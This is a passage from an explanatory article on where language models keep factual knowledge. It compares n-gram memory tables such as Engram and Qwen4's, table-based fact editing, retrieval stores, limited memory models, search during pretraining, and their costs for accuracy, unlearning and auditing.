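2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three. At "Wales", these are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales". Such short sequences are known as n-grams.
3. It applies eight fixed formulas, called hash functions, to each n-gram. Each formula gives the number of a row in a table of vectors. There are far more possible n-grams than rows, so unrelated n-grams sometimes share a row, but two of them are unlikely to share all eight.
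4. It joins the 16 vectors from these rows into one long vector, e.
5. It compares e with the hidden state h, which already reflects the earlier text, and calculates a gate between 0 and 1.
6. It multiplies the retrieved information by the gate and adds the result to the hidden state.

Leaving out a minor step that mixes neighbouring positions, the last two steps are

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

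new h = h + α·W_V e

W_K and W_V are learned matrices, d is the number of entries in the hidden state, "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the comparison gives 2, the gate is 0.88 and most of the retrieved vector gets through, while a result of −2 gives a gate of 0.12. This lets the gate suppress a row that doesn't fit the context, either because the phrase has another meaning there or because an unrelated phrase shares the row.

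The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can work them out before it runs the model. It can keep the table in ordinary memory and fetch the rows while the graphics processor computes the first layer. In a test with a table of 100 billion parameters, this slowed the model by at most 2.8%.

### How much of a model should be a table?

Cheng and colleagues studied how a mixture-of-experts model should divide its spare parameters, those it doesn't use for a given token, between experts and an Engram table. They kept the total number of parameters and the number used per token constant, and changed only the split.

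The average penalty on new text followed a U-shaped curve as the table's share of the spare parameters grew. In models with 9.9 billion parameters, it fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 with about 20% in the table, which lowers perplexity by about 1.4%. It then rose, and at about 60% the table no longer gave any advantage. The best share was between 20% and 25% at both model sizes they tried. They conclude that a table saves the model from reconstructing fixed patterns but can't replace experts when the answer depends on context.

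They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts in each layer to choose from. The other had 55, which freed 5.7 billion parameters for an Engram table. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

| Test | Experts only | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
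| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

The paper's summary reports a 3.4-point gain on MMLU, but in the detailed results that gain is on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.

Surprisingly, the memory helped with reasoning more than with recalling facts. Cheng and colleagues explain that looking up familiar phrases leaves more layers free for other work. As evidence, they found that the hidden states for names at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the other model. The Engram model was also better at finding several items hidden in a long document, scoring 97.0% against 84.2%, perhaps because it needed less of its attention for nearby words.

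Both models had the same total number of parameters, so the small gains on TriviaQA and PopQA make sense if a model's capacity for facts depends mainly on that total, as Li found. When the researchers enlarged the table to 18.5 billion parameters without removing any more experts, the PopQA score rose to 21.2%.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, an independent comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team (2026), supports the trade-off but not the gains in reasoning. With the total number of parameters fixed, the penalty was again lowest when about a quarter of them went to the table. But that model did no better overall than one with experts alone. It scored 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard and 73.7% on GSM8K, compared with 65.7% and 74.8% for the experts-only model. Qwen's models trained on 300 tokens for each parameter in use, compared with about 69 for DeepSeek's, so the table's advantage may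 shrink with longer training.

The Qwen team saw clearer benefits when they added a table without removing experts. In one series, the score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 53.4% to 57.6%, and on GSM8K from 59.2% to 64.0%. Making the table four times larger further lowered the penalty for poor predictions and improved results on Chinese tests of general knowledge, but it slightly reduced the scores on BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K.

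### What happens with the table switched off

Cheng and colleagues trained a model with Engram and then blocked the table's output to find out what the table contributes. On factual tests, the model kept 29% to 44% of its original score, with TriviaQA the worst affected. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage supplied with the question, it kept 81% to 93%. They concluded that the table is the main store of factual knowledge and that the rest of the network handles text in the prompt.

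This would be close to the separation that Karpathy wants, but other results in the same experiment complicate it. In a blog post, *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, Kellogg (2026) calculated that removing the table eliminated 33% of the score on BIG-Bench Hard, 38% on GSM8K and 64% on MATH. The loss on MATH was as large as on many of the factual tests. Kellogg suggests that the table may supply some of the know-how needed for mathematics, such as when to use a formula.

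The experiment may also exaggerate what the table stores. The model was trained with the table, so blocking it produced hidden states unlike those the later layers were trained on. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say it is why they concentrate on factual recall and reading, where the results were clearest. But it may affect factual recall too. They don't specify which model they tested, but if it was the one with 26.7 billion parameters, its TriviaQA score would have dropped to about 15%, while an ordinary model with 4.1 billion parameters and no table scored 33.0%. The rest of the Engram model has far more parameters than the ordinary model and presumably stores many facts, but it may be unable to recall them when it can't recognise the names in the question as usual.

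A fairer test would be to train a model with the table switched off some of the time, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. Removing an equal number of experts would also show how much damage to expect from losing any part of a trained model.

### Facts, names or set phrases

An n-gram table is an odd place to keep facts, because it selects rows by wording. In "The capital of France is", the three tokens ending at "France" are "capital of France", and the row for that phrase could point straight to Paris. But "France's capital" selects different rows, and in "France is a republic, and its capital is" no three consecutive tokens include both the country and the relation. A table that stored the fact only under "capital of France" would have the same weakness as the small models that could complete one form of a sentence but not another.

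The table could instead store general information about France under phrases that end in its name. Attention would then extract the capital, as in the three-step account of recall, and the table would take over part of the first step, subject enrichment. This fits the Diana example and would explain why blocking the table harms recall so badly even if many facts are stored elsewhere.

Cheng and colleagues give some direct evidence from the gate, which they show opens widely at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", and set phrases such as "By the way". In Chinese text, it does the same for idioms and the name of Zhang Zhongjing, an ancient Chinese physician. They chose the clearest of the eight gates for each example, and some of the others followed no pattern they could interpret. The largest gain in the main comparison, 7.5 points, was on a test of matching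 lines of classical Chinese poetry, where memorised wording should be especially useful.

This suggests that the table holds mainly names and set phrases, along with some of what the model associates with them. A set phrase such as "by the way" is not a fact in any useful sense, and a model that lost it would be worse at English. The table therefore holds what a model can recognise from a few adjacent words, while the rest of the model works out what depends on a longer stretch of text. This division overlaps with the one between facts and reasoning but isn't the same.

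### The table in Qwen4

N-gram tables have moved quickly from research into widely available models. In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters and a further 51 billion in an n-gram table. Constantin (2026) described the model as an early look at Qwen4's design in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*. The largest Qwen4 model, Qwen4-Max, has a table of 328 billion parameters, according to Guyot (2026) in *Qwen4-Max*.

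Alibaba released the weights of a smaller version on 4 December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The name refers to 35 billion parameters, of which the model uses about 3 billion for each token. Kellogg reports that the table adds 20.5 billion and that a separate module for drafting several tokens at once adds 2 billion. The total agrees with the 57 billion listed on Qwen's page for the model. File sizes in Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running the model at home, are also consistent with Kellogg's figure for the table. At roughly 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 62.3 GB with the table and 40.5 GB without it, and the difference of 21.8 GB is about right for 20.5 billion parameters.

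The lookup closely follows Engram's. Qwen4 looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens separately, reads eight rows for each, and adds the result at the second layer. Each row has 128 numbers, so the model reads 2,048 numbers per token, or one in every 10 million of the numbers in the table. A user can leave the table on a solid-state drive and keep only the rest of the model in working memory.

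Kellogg sees this as Karpathy's cognitive core in practice, because it moves "arcane knowledge" away from the part that reasons. The hardware keeps the two apart, but the training doesn't ensure that facts stay out of the other 35 billion parameters. Those parameters also learn from ordinary text, and nothing in the design penalises them for storing facts such as birthdays. If some obscure facts end up in the table, the rest of the model may have more room for other things. But it still contains facts, and at 35 billion parameters it is far larger than the core Karpathy had in mind.

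### Changing a fact in the table

A separate table might at least make facts easier to update. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried this by changing only rows in the table. Like ROME, their method first finds a vector that gives the new answer, then changes weights to produce that vector.

The main difficulty is that several wordings of one fact use different rows, while one row may serve many facts. To deal with the first problem, the method asks the model to write several versions of the statement it wants to change. It then looks for a single change to the table's output, at the subject's last token, that makes the new answer likely in all of them. To deal with the second, it works out the changes to all the rows together, by minimising

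‖AU − B‖² + λ₁‖u₁‖² + λ₂‖u₂‖² + …

Each row of the matrix A represents one wording and has a 1 for every n-gram that wording uses. B contains the desired changes in the table's output. U contains the changes to the stored vectors, u₁, u₂ and so on. The penalties λ₁, λ₂ and so on are larger for short or common n-grams, because unrelated text is more likely to use them.

Suppose a researcher wants a model to say that the capital of France is Lyon. For simplicity, suppose also that each stored vector is a single number and that the output must rise by 1. The researcher can change the vectors for "of France", which also appears in phrases like "the south of France", and for the rarer "capital of France". If the penalties for changing them are 1 and 0.1 respectively, the best solution raises the first by 0.08 and the second by 0.83. Together they supply about 92% of the desired change, and text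 about the south of France is hardly affected.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with an n-gram table. After 2,000 successive edits from CounterFact, the scores were as follows, in per cent:

| Method | New fact | Reworded question | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit, which changes the experts | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
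| Ordinary training of the subject's rows | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Changing only the table did much less harm to unrelated facts than changing the experts. Ordinary training of the same kind of table rows protected those facts equally well, but the edits often failed when the question was reworded. EngramEdit's advantage on reworded questions therefore comes from spreading a change over many phrasings, rather than from the table alone. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general language tasks, though it became noticeably worse at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

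On questions that combine several facts, EngramEdit did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning when the model had to answer at once. When the model could reason step by step, it was right nearly three times as often with EngramEdit as with the next best method. As the model writes out each intermediate fact, the names in its text can trigger the changed rows. This may be an advantage over ROME-style edits, which often leave related answers unchanged.

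Sensitivity to wording is still the main weakness. About 2% of the reworded questions used none of the rows changed for the fact, and these accounted for half of the failures on reworded questions. Over 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions occurred when a question happened to use a changed row.

But an edit is easy to find and undo. When Cai and colleagues restored the original rows for a fact, the model on average favoured the old answer again, while restoring the same number of other rows made no difference. Kellogg imagines developers releasing small, numbered updates to the table and withdrawing any that went wrong. He also cites a study in which training only the table preserved a related model's existing skills better than a standard form of fine-tuning, but taught it less of the new material.

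As with ROME, a successful edit shows that a row can hold a new fact, but not that the original fact was in the table. The researchers also edited only one model, and neither Engram nor Qwen4 uses its exact design. CounterFact mostly checks short answers, which is an easier test than having the model write freely.

Updating such a table also takes more work than changing an entry in a readable database, because each new fact requires several wordings and a calculation to find the right vectors. For this reason, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of memory in *Mixture-of-Memories*. They attach trained memory modules to a frozen model for knowledge that seldom changes, and add new facts to a separate store without retraining.

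## Keeping facts outside the model

A database or a collection of documents is easier to inspect and correct than an n-gram table. A model that relied on such a source would have less need to store facts in its weights, but it would have to detect when it needs a fact, look up the right one and use the result.

### Adding a source without removing the facts

Most systems that look things up use an ordinary model that has already learned many facts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Two older designs connect the source more closely to the model. kNN-LM (2020) searches a store of text for passages similar to the current one and blends the words that followed them into its prediction. RETRO (2022) retrieves chunks of text and passes them to the network through a special form of attention. None of these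 methods stops the model from storing the same facts in its weights.

An external source and a model's weights can disagree, and the model may ignore a retrieved passage or mix it with facts from its weights. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) fine-tuned existing Qwen3 models to query a database of knowledge triples as they write. When a model is about to state the population of Paris, it produces a special token for "population" and names Paris, and a program inserts the number from the database. The researchers report that the models use the database's value even when it contradicts what they learned earlier. But the old fact is still in the weights, and the models use it when the database has no answer. The researchers trained them to do this by making 10% of the lookups in the training text fail.

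### Why a lookup needs so few parameters

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compared the two ways of answering mathematically. Suppose a database lists N names, each with several attributes, and attribute a has Vₐ possible values. A model with P parameters of b bits each can be in at most 2^(bP) different states. To be able to store any possible database, it needs at least one state for each, which gives

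P ≥ (N / b) × (log₂V₁ + log₂V₂ + …)

In their experiments, each invented person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which together take about 31 bits to specify. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a storage capacity of 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, each person takes about 16 parameters, however the model is trained.

A model that queries a database doesn't have to grow in this way. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight blocks can answer questions about a database with any number of names. Its size depends only on the number of attributes, growing at most with the square of that number. They prove this by describing how the network could work. Given "What is the capital of France?", it would take four steps:

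1. **Recognise the attribute.** Attention heads detect the fixed phrases that belong to each kind of question, here "What is the capital of", and record the result in the hidden state.
2. **Begin the query.** The network writes the opening that goes with this attribute, such as "FIND capital FOR".
3. **Copy the name.** It copies "France" from the question, and can count spaces to work out where a name ends.
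4. **Copy the answer.** The database returns "Paris", and the network copies it into a sentence.

No step uses information about France, so the same network works for every country. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. It also assumes that every question follows a known template and that the database is correct.

To find out what training produces, the researchers trained two-layer transformers with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters and looked for the smallest that could recall at least 95% of the facts. Models that answered from their weights needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact. For models that used a database, the required size stopped growing at about 1,000 facts. When trained on fewer facts, these models memorised the database, and on a new one they did worse than a program that gives the same answer to every question. When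 trained on more, they learned the general rule for writing a query. A model may therefore have to see many facts to learn how to look them up, even if it doesn't need to store them.

Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned SmolLM2 and Llama models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50,000 such facts. Given enough facts, the models learned to use the database in fewer than 20 training steps, and their scores hardly changed on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Memorising the facts instead lowered those scores, especially in small models. The researchers attribute this partly to limited capacity, but 50,000 of these facts contain only about 400,000 bits, a tiny part of what even the smallest model could hold. Interference from the fine-tuning itself seems a likelier cause.

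### Limited memory language models

These fine-tuned models still had the facts they learned in pretraining. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep facts out of the model from the start. They call the result a limited memory language model.

Their method starts by marking facts in the training text. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and the researchers used the best of these examples to train a smaller model, which then marked a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. The smaller model inserted a lookup before each marked fact. In the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", it placed a query for (Napoleon, Birth Date) and the returned value just before the date. The values went into a database of 54.6 million triples.

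During pretraining, the penalty leaves out the returned values:

penalty = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Here mₜ is 0 for tokens in a returned value and 1 for all others. The date also appears in the original sentence, where it does count towards the penalty, but by then the model can copy it from the lookup. Training therefore rewards the model for writing a good query and copying the result, but rewards it little for memorising the date.

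When a model with 382 million parameters trained in this way wrote biographies, a trusted source supported 31.9% of its statements. The figure was 14.0% for an ordinary model with the same design and training text, and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Disconnecting the database lowered the first model's figure to 12.8%.

They also tested how many facts to move out of the model. They ranked facts by how much a lookup helped the model predict them, then trained models to look up different shares of them, starting with the hardest to learn. The more facts a model looked up, the better it predicted text and the more accurate its biographies were, while its language understanding scores stayed about the same. These results don't support Karpathy's idea of keeping a basic curriculum of common facts in the weights. But the tests were simple and the models small, and a wider range of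 tasks might show that keeping those facts in the weights is useful.

### Searching with a hidden state

Knowledge triples suit an encyclopaedia better than ordinary web text, and writing a query takes extra tokens. In *Co-LMLM*, some of the same researchers at Cornell University replaced the triples with short pieces of text and the written query with a vector. The new model works as follows:

1. It produces a special token when it is about to state a fact.
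2. A program takes the model's hidden state at that token and searches a store for the closest matching vector.
3. The program inserts the piece of text stored with that vector, such as "Paris".
4. The model continues writing and normally restates the inserted text.

The penalty again leaves out the inserted text. A second term teaches the model to produce useful search vectors. An annotating model writes a question for each fact, such as "What is the capital of France?", and training brings the vector for the question, q, close to the vector at the fact's position in the document, f:

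search penalty = −log [exp(f·q/τ) / Σₖ exp(f·qₖ/τ)]

The sum covers all the questions in the batch, and τ is 0.07. If f has a similarity of 0.9 to the right question and 0.7 to the only other one, the fraction is about 0.95, so the penalty is small. The researchers also apply the formula in the other direction, from question to document, and average the two results. After training, they run the model over the whole collection and store its vector for every fact. When the model then begins a sentence about the French capital, its hidden state should resemble the vectors stored for sentences that stated the same fact.

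The Cornell researchers trained a model with 360 million parameters on Wikipedia and gave it a store of about 240 million facts from the same text. They compared it with an ordinary model of the same design and training text. These are the scores in per cent:

| Test | Ordinary model | With the store | Store disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (difficult factual questions) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
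| TriviaQA (trivia) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA (little-known subjects) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (supported statements in biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

On five tests of language understanding and common sense, the model with the store averaged 40.6% and the ordinary model 41.8%. Guessing would give 30.7%, so both models were too weak for this to be a demanding comparison. Two models trained on 90 billion tokens of educational web text averaged 55.1% and 55.0%.

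Some facts still entered the weights. With the store disconnected, the model completed more than a quarter of the T-REx statements correctly, and its biographies were more accurate than the ordinary model's. It may have guessed some of these answers from general patterns, but it also learned some facts because the annotation was imperfect. In a sample of 25 documents, the annotating models found 97% of the facts, and 76% of their annotations were fully correct. Some of the questions they wrote revealed facts that appeared later in the document.

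### How much comes from having a source

The version trained on web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. The comparison favours the small model because the test is meant to measure what models can recall from their weights, and this model could look up the answers.

A fairer comparison gives an ordinary model a source too. The researchers did this by adding four Wikipedia passages to the prompt, with these results for the models trained on web text:

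| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary, with passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM, with passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

The ordinary model given passages did better than Co-LMLM on two of the four tests. Much of the improvement in accuracy therefore comes from having a source, not from keeping facts out of the weights. Co-LMLM's clearest advantage was on little-known subjects, where a precise lookup seems to help more than a few passages found by matching keywords.

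Most of its remaining errors came from the lookup. The researchers examined 100 PopQA questions, of which the model trained on web text got 45 wrong. It retrieved the wrong text for 32 of these and failed to look up the relevant fact for 12. It retrieved the right answer but failed to use it only once. When asked for the director of the film *The Photo*, it retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then text about a photographic magazine. Some of the questions were ambiguous. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman.

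Forcing the model to search before every answer isn't a complete solution. Across all 1,399 PopQA questions, it fixed 101 wrong answers but made 63 correct answers wrong.

### Learning to search during pretraining

A model can also learn to use an ordinary search engine during pretraining, without a special store of facts. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) inserted search queries into ordinary web text, along with results from a collection of 134 million web documents. The training penalty covers the queries and all of the original text, but not the results. Facts in the original text still count towards the penalty, as in Zhao and colleagues' method, but here the search result just before a fact doesn't always contain it.

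The researchers trained search models with 400 million, 1.4 billion and 3.3 billion parameters. For each size, they also trained an ordinary model with the same amount of computation. Processing the search results used part of that computation, so the largest search model trained on 64 billion tokens of original text, while the ordinary model of the same size trained on about 100 billion, some of them repeated.

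They then tested the models on eight sets of factual questions, four of which required combining facts. All the models had access to web search. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Stage | 1.4B, search in pretraining | 3.3B, ordinary | 3.3B, search in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 30.3 | 23.9 | 32.0 |
| After standard fine-tuning | 27.8 | 27.5 | 33.7 |
| After fine-tuning with many searches | 36.0 | 36.9 | 39.4 |

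The smaller search model roughly matched or beat the larger ordinary one, using about a fifth of the computation. The scoring changed after pretraining, so the first row isn't comparable with the others. Fine-tuning with many searches removed most of the ordinary model's disadvantage, which suggests that developers can teach much of this skill after pretraining. The benefit of early training also shrank as the models grew. After the search-heavy fine-tuning, it was 3.8 points at 400 million parameters and 2.5 points at 3.3 billion.

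Without search, the models trained to search did worse than the ordinary ones. At 3.3 billion parameters, the search model averaged 14.6% after pretraining and the ordinary model 16.7%. After the search-heavy fine-tuning, the search model's average dropped to 5.0%, against 15.4% for the ordinary model. The fine-tuning can hardly have erased most of the search model's facts, so it probably made the model less able to answer without searching first. The search model also scored 2.5 points lower on general tests after pretraining, but the gap narrowed to 0.7 points after this fine-tuning.

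The quality of the search results used in training also mattered. In a test with 360-million-parameter models, the researchers replaced the usual results with summaries that always contained the answer. The resulting model predicted text very well when given such summaries, but its perplexity rose from 5.0 to 10.1 when it ran its own searches. The perplexity of the model trained on ordinary, imperfect results rose only from 7.4 to 7.8, and that model answered more questions correctly. Limited memory models may have a similar weakness, because the lookups in their training text always return the value stated in the document.

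### Questions that need more than one lookup

Looking up a single fact is the easiest case. The largest search model was also given questions that each combine two facts, taken from a test called MuSiQue, and could make two searches for each. It answered only 14.1% correctly, even after fine-tuning with many searches. Larger models are much better at combining facts in a prompt, as Greenblatt's tests showed, but they first need to find the right facts.

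The Russian technology company Yandex distinguishes these two kinds of question in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an open model with 80 billion parameters. The developers wrote one test of short factual questions, such as which city the jalapeño pepper is named after, and note that web search makes many of them much easier. Their harder test includes questions such as how to order the capybara, guinea pig, mara and rock cavy by size. Even with web search, a model must compare facts or check claims to answer many of these.

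The developers say a base model should reason over the text it receives and retain broad knowledge of people, events, culture and science. They trained theirs on 17.5 trillion tokens and chose data partly to improve its factual recall. Without search, it scored 86.5% on the short Russian questions, compared with 83.2% for a DeepSeek model with 284 billion parameters. On the English-language TriviaQA, it scored 79.0% and the DeepSeek model scored 89.4%. A developer can therefore partly choose which facts a model of limited size learns.

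The same developers also included examples of tool use in pretraining, and found that this improved the model's later training as an agent. They treat stored knowledge and tool use as complementary. None of these studies tests whether broad knowledge makes a model better at searching, which would require comparing models with the same search training but different amounts of stored knowledge.

### Updating and deleting facts

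Correcting a fact in an external store is simple if the fact has only one entry, but a store built from a large collection of text may contain the same fact many times. The larger of the two Co-LMLM stores has about 2.2 billion entries, and an outdated statement could remain in many of them. Each entry is linked to its source document, which should help a developer find the outdated ones.

Access to current information also doesn't guarantee current answers. Ponkshe and colleagues tested their models on 500 questions from April 2026, many about facts that change over time. After fine-tuning with many searches, the largest search model got 25.4% right and the ordinary model 24.2%. Neither reached 10% on facts that change quickly.

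The evidence on deletion is stronger. TOFU, a standard test of unlearning, uses 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. A model learns about all of them and then has to forget some. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never learned about those authors. Zhao and colleagues and the Co-LMLM researchers both tested forgetting 5% of the data, or ten authors. They deleted those authors' entries from the store without changing the weights. A statistical test could not distinguish the results from those of a model that had never learned about the ten authors, and answers on other subjects did not get worse. NPO, an unlearning method that retrains the weights, worsened the models' answers about the authors they were meant to remember.

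This test suits a limited memory model, because the researchers had marked the facts about the invented authors so that the model would learn to look them up. If the annotating model missed a fact and the language model stored it in its weights, deleting an entry can't remove it. A real person's details might also be scattered across many entries, including entries about other people.

### Oversight and dependence on the source

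A readable store lets an auditor see which text a model retrieved and where it came from. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain whose customer service program has no reason to answer questions about prescription medicine. If the database contains nothing about medicine, the program's attempt to look it up fails, and the operator can detect the failure.

The record is only partial. If no stored vector is similar enough, Co-LMLM continues without a lookup and writes from its weights. In the test passages that Crespin and colleagues generated from a general database, 22% of the tokens came directly from lookups. An auditor could trace those tokens to a particular triple, but not the wording around them, which can also contain claims. The model can also draw the wrong conclusion from a retrieved fact.

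A model that relies more on its source is also easier to mislead. Ponkshe and colleagues altered search results to support false answers, such as that Albert Einstein was born in 1889 rather than 1879. After fine-tuning with many searches, the models that had learned to search in pretraining moved further towards the false answers than the ordinary models did. The same tendency lets them accept a genuine correction. To tell a correction from an error, a model needs other evidence, which could come from further sources or from what it already knows.

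### Delay, storage and scale

Lookups take time. Co-LMLM takes about 2 milliseconds to form a search vector, compared with about 29 for a similar model that writes out a question, but these figures exclude the search itself. Every result also lengthens the text the model has to process. A model that searches the web depends on an internet connection and on another company's service.

The store can also be much larger than the model. With the compression settings listed in the Co-LMLM paper, the vectors should take up about 58 GB for the Wikipedia store and about 210 GB for the larger one, not counting the text. The model's weights need less than 1 GB at 16 bits each. Most of the store can be kept in cheaper storage if slower lookups are acceptable, but a small model with a store this size would be hard to fit on a phone.

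The search vectors are the model's own hidden states, so fine-tuning the model may make them a poor match for the stored vectors. A developer could rebuild the store by running the fine-tuned model over the whole collection again. The researchers say that adapting a store after fine-tuning is an important open problem.

The largest limited memory model in these two studies has 382 million parameters, and the largest model trained by Ponkshe and colleagues has 3.3 billion. Neither group tested its models on difficult mathematics, programming or long tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't have to memorise facts can use more of its capacity for reasoning, but their models performed only about as well as ordinary ones on tests of language understanding. If the freed capacity helps with reasoning, these experiments were too small and their tests too simple to detect it.
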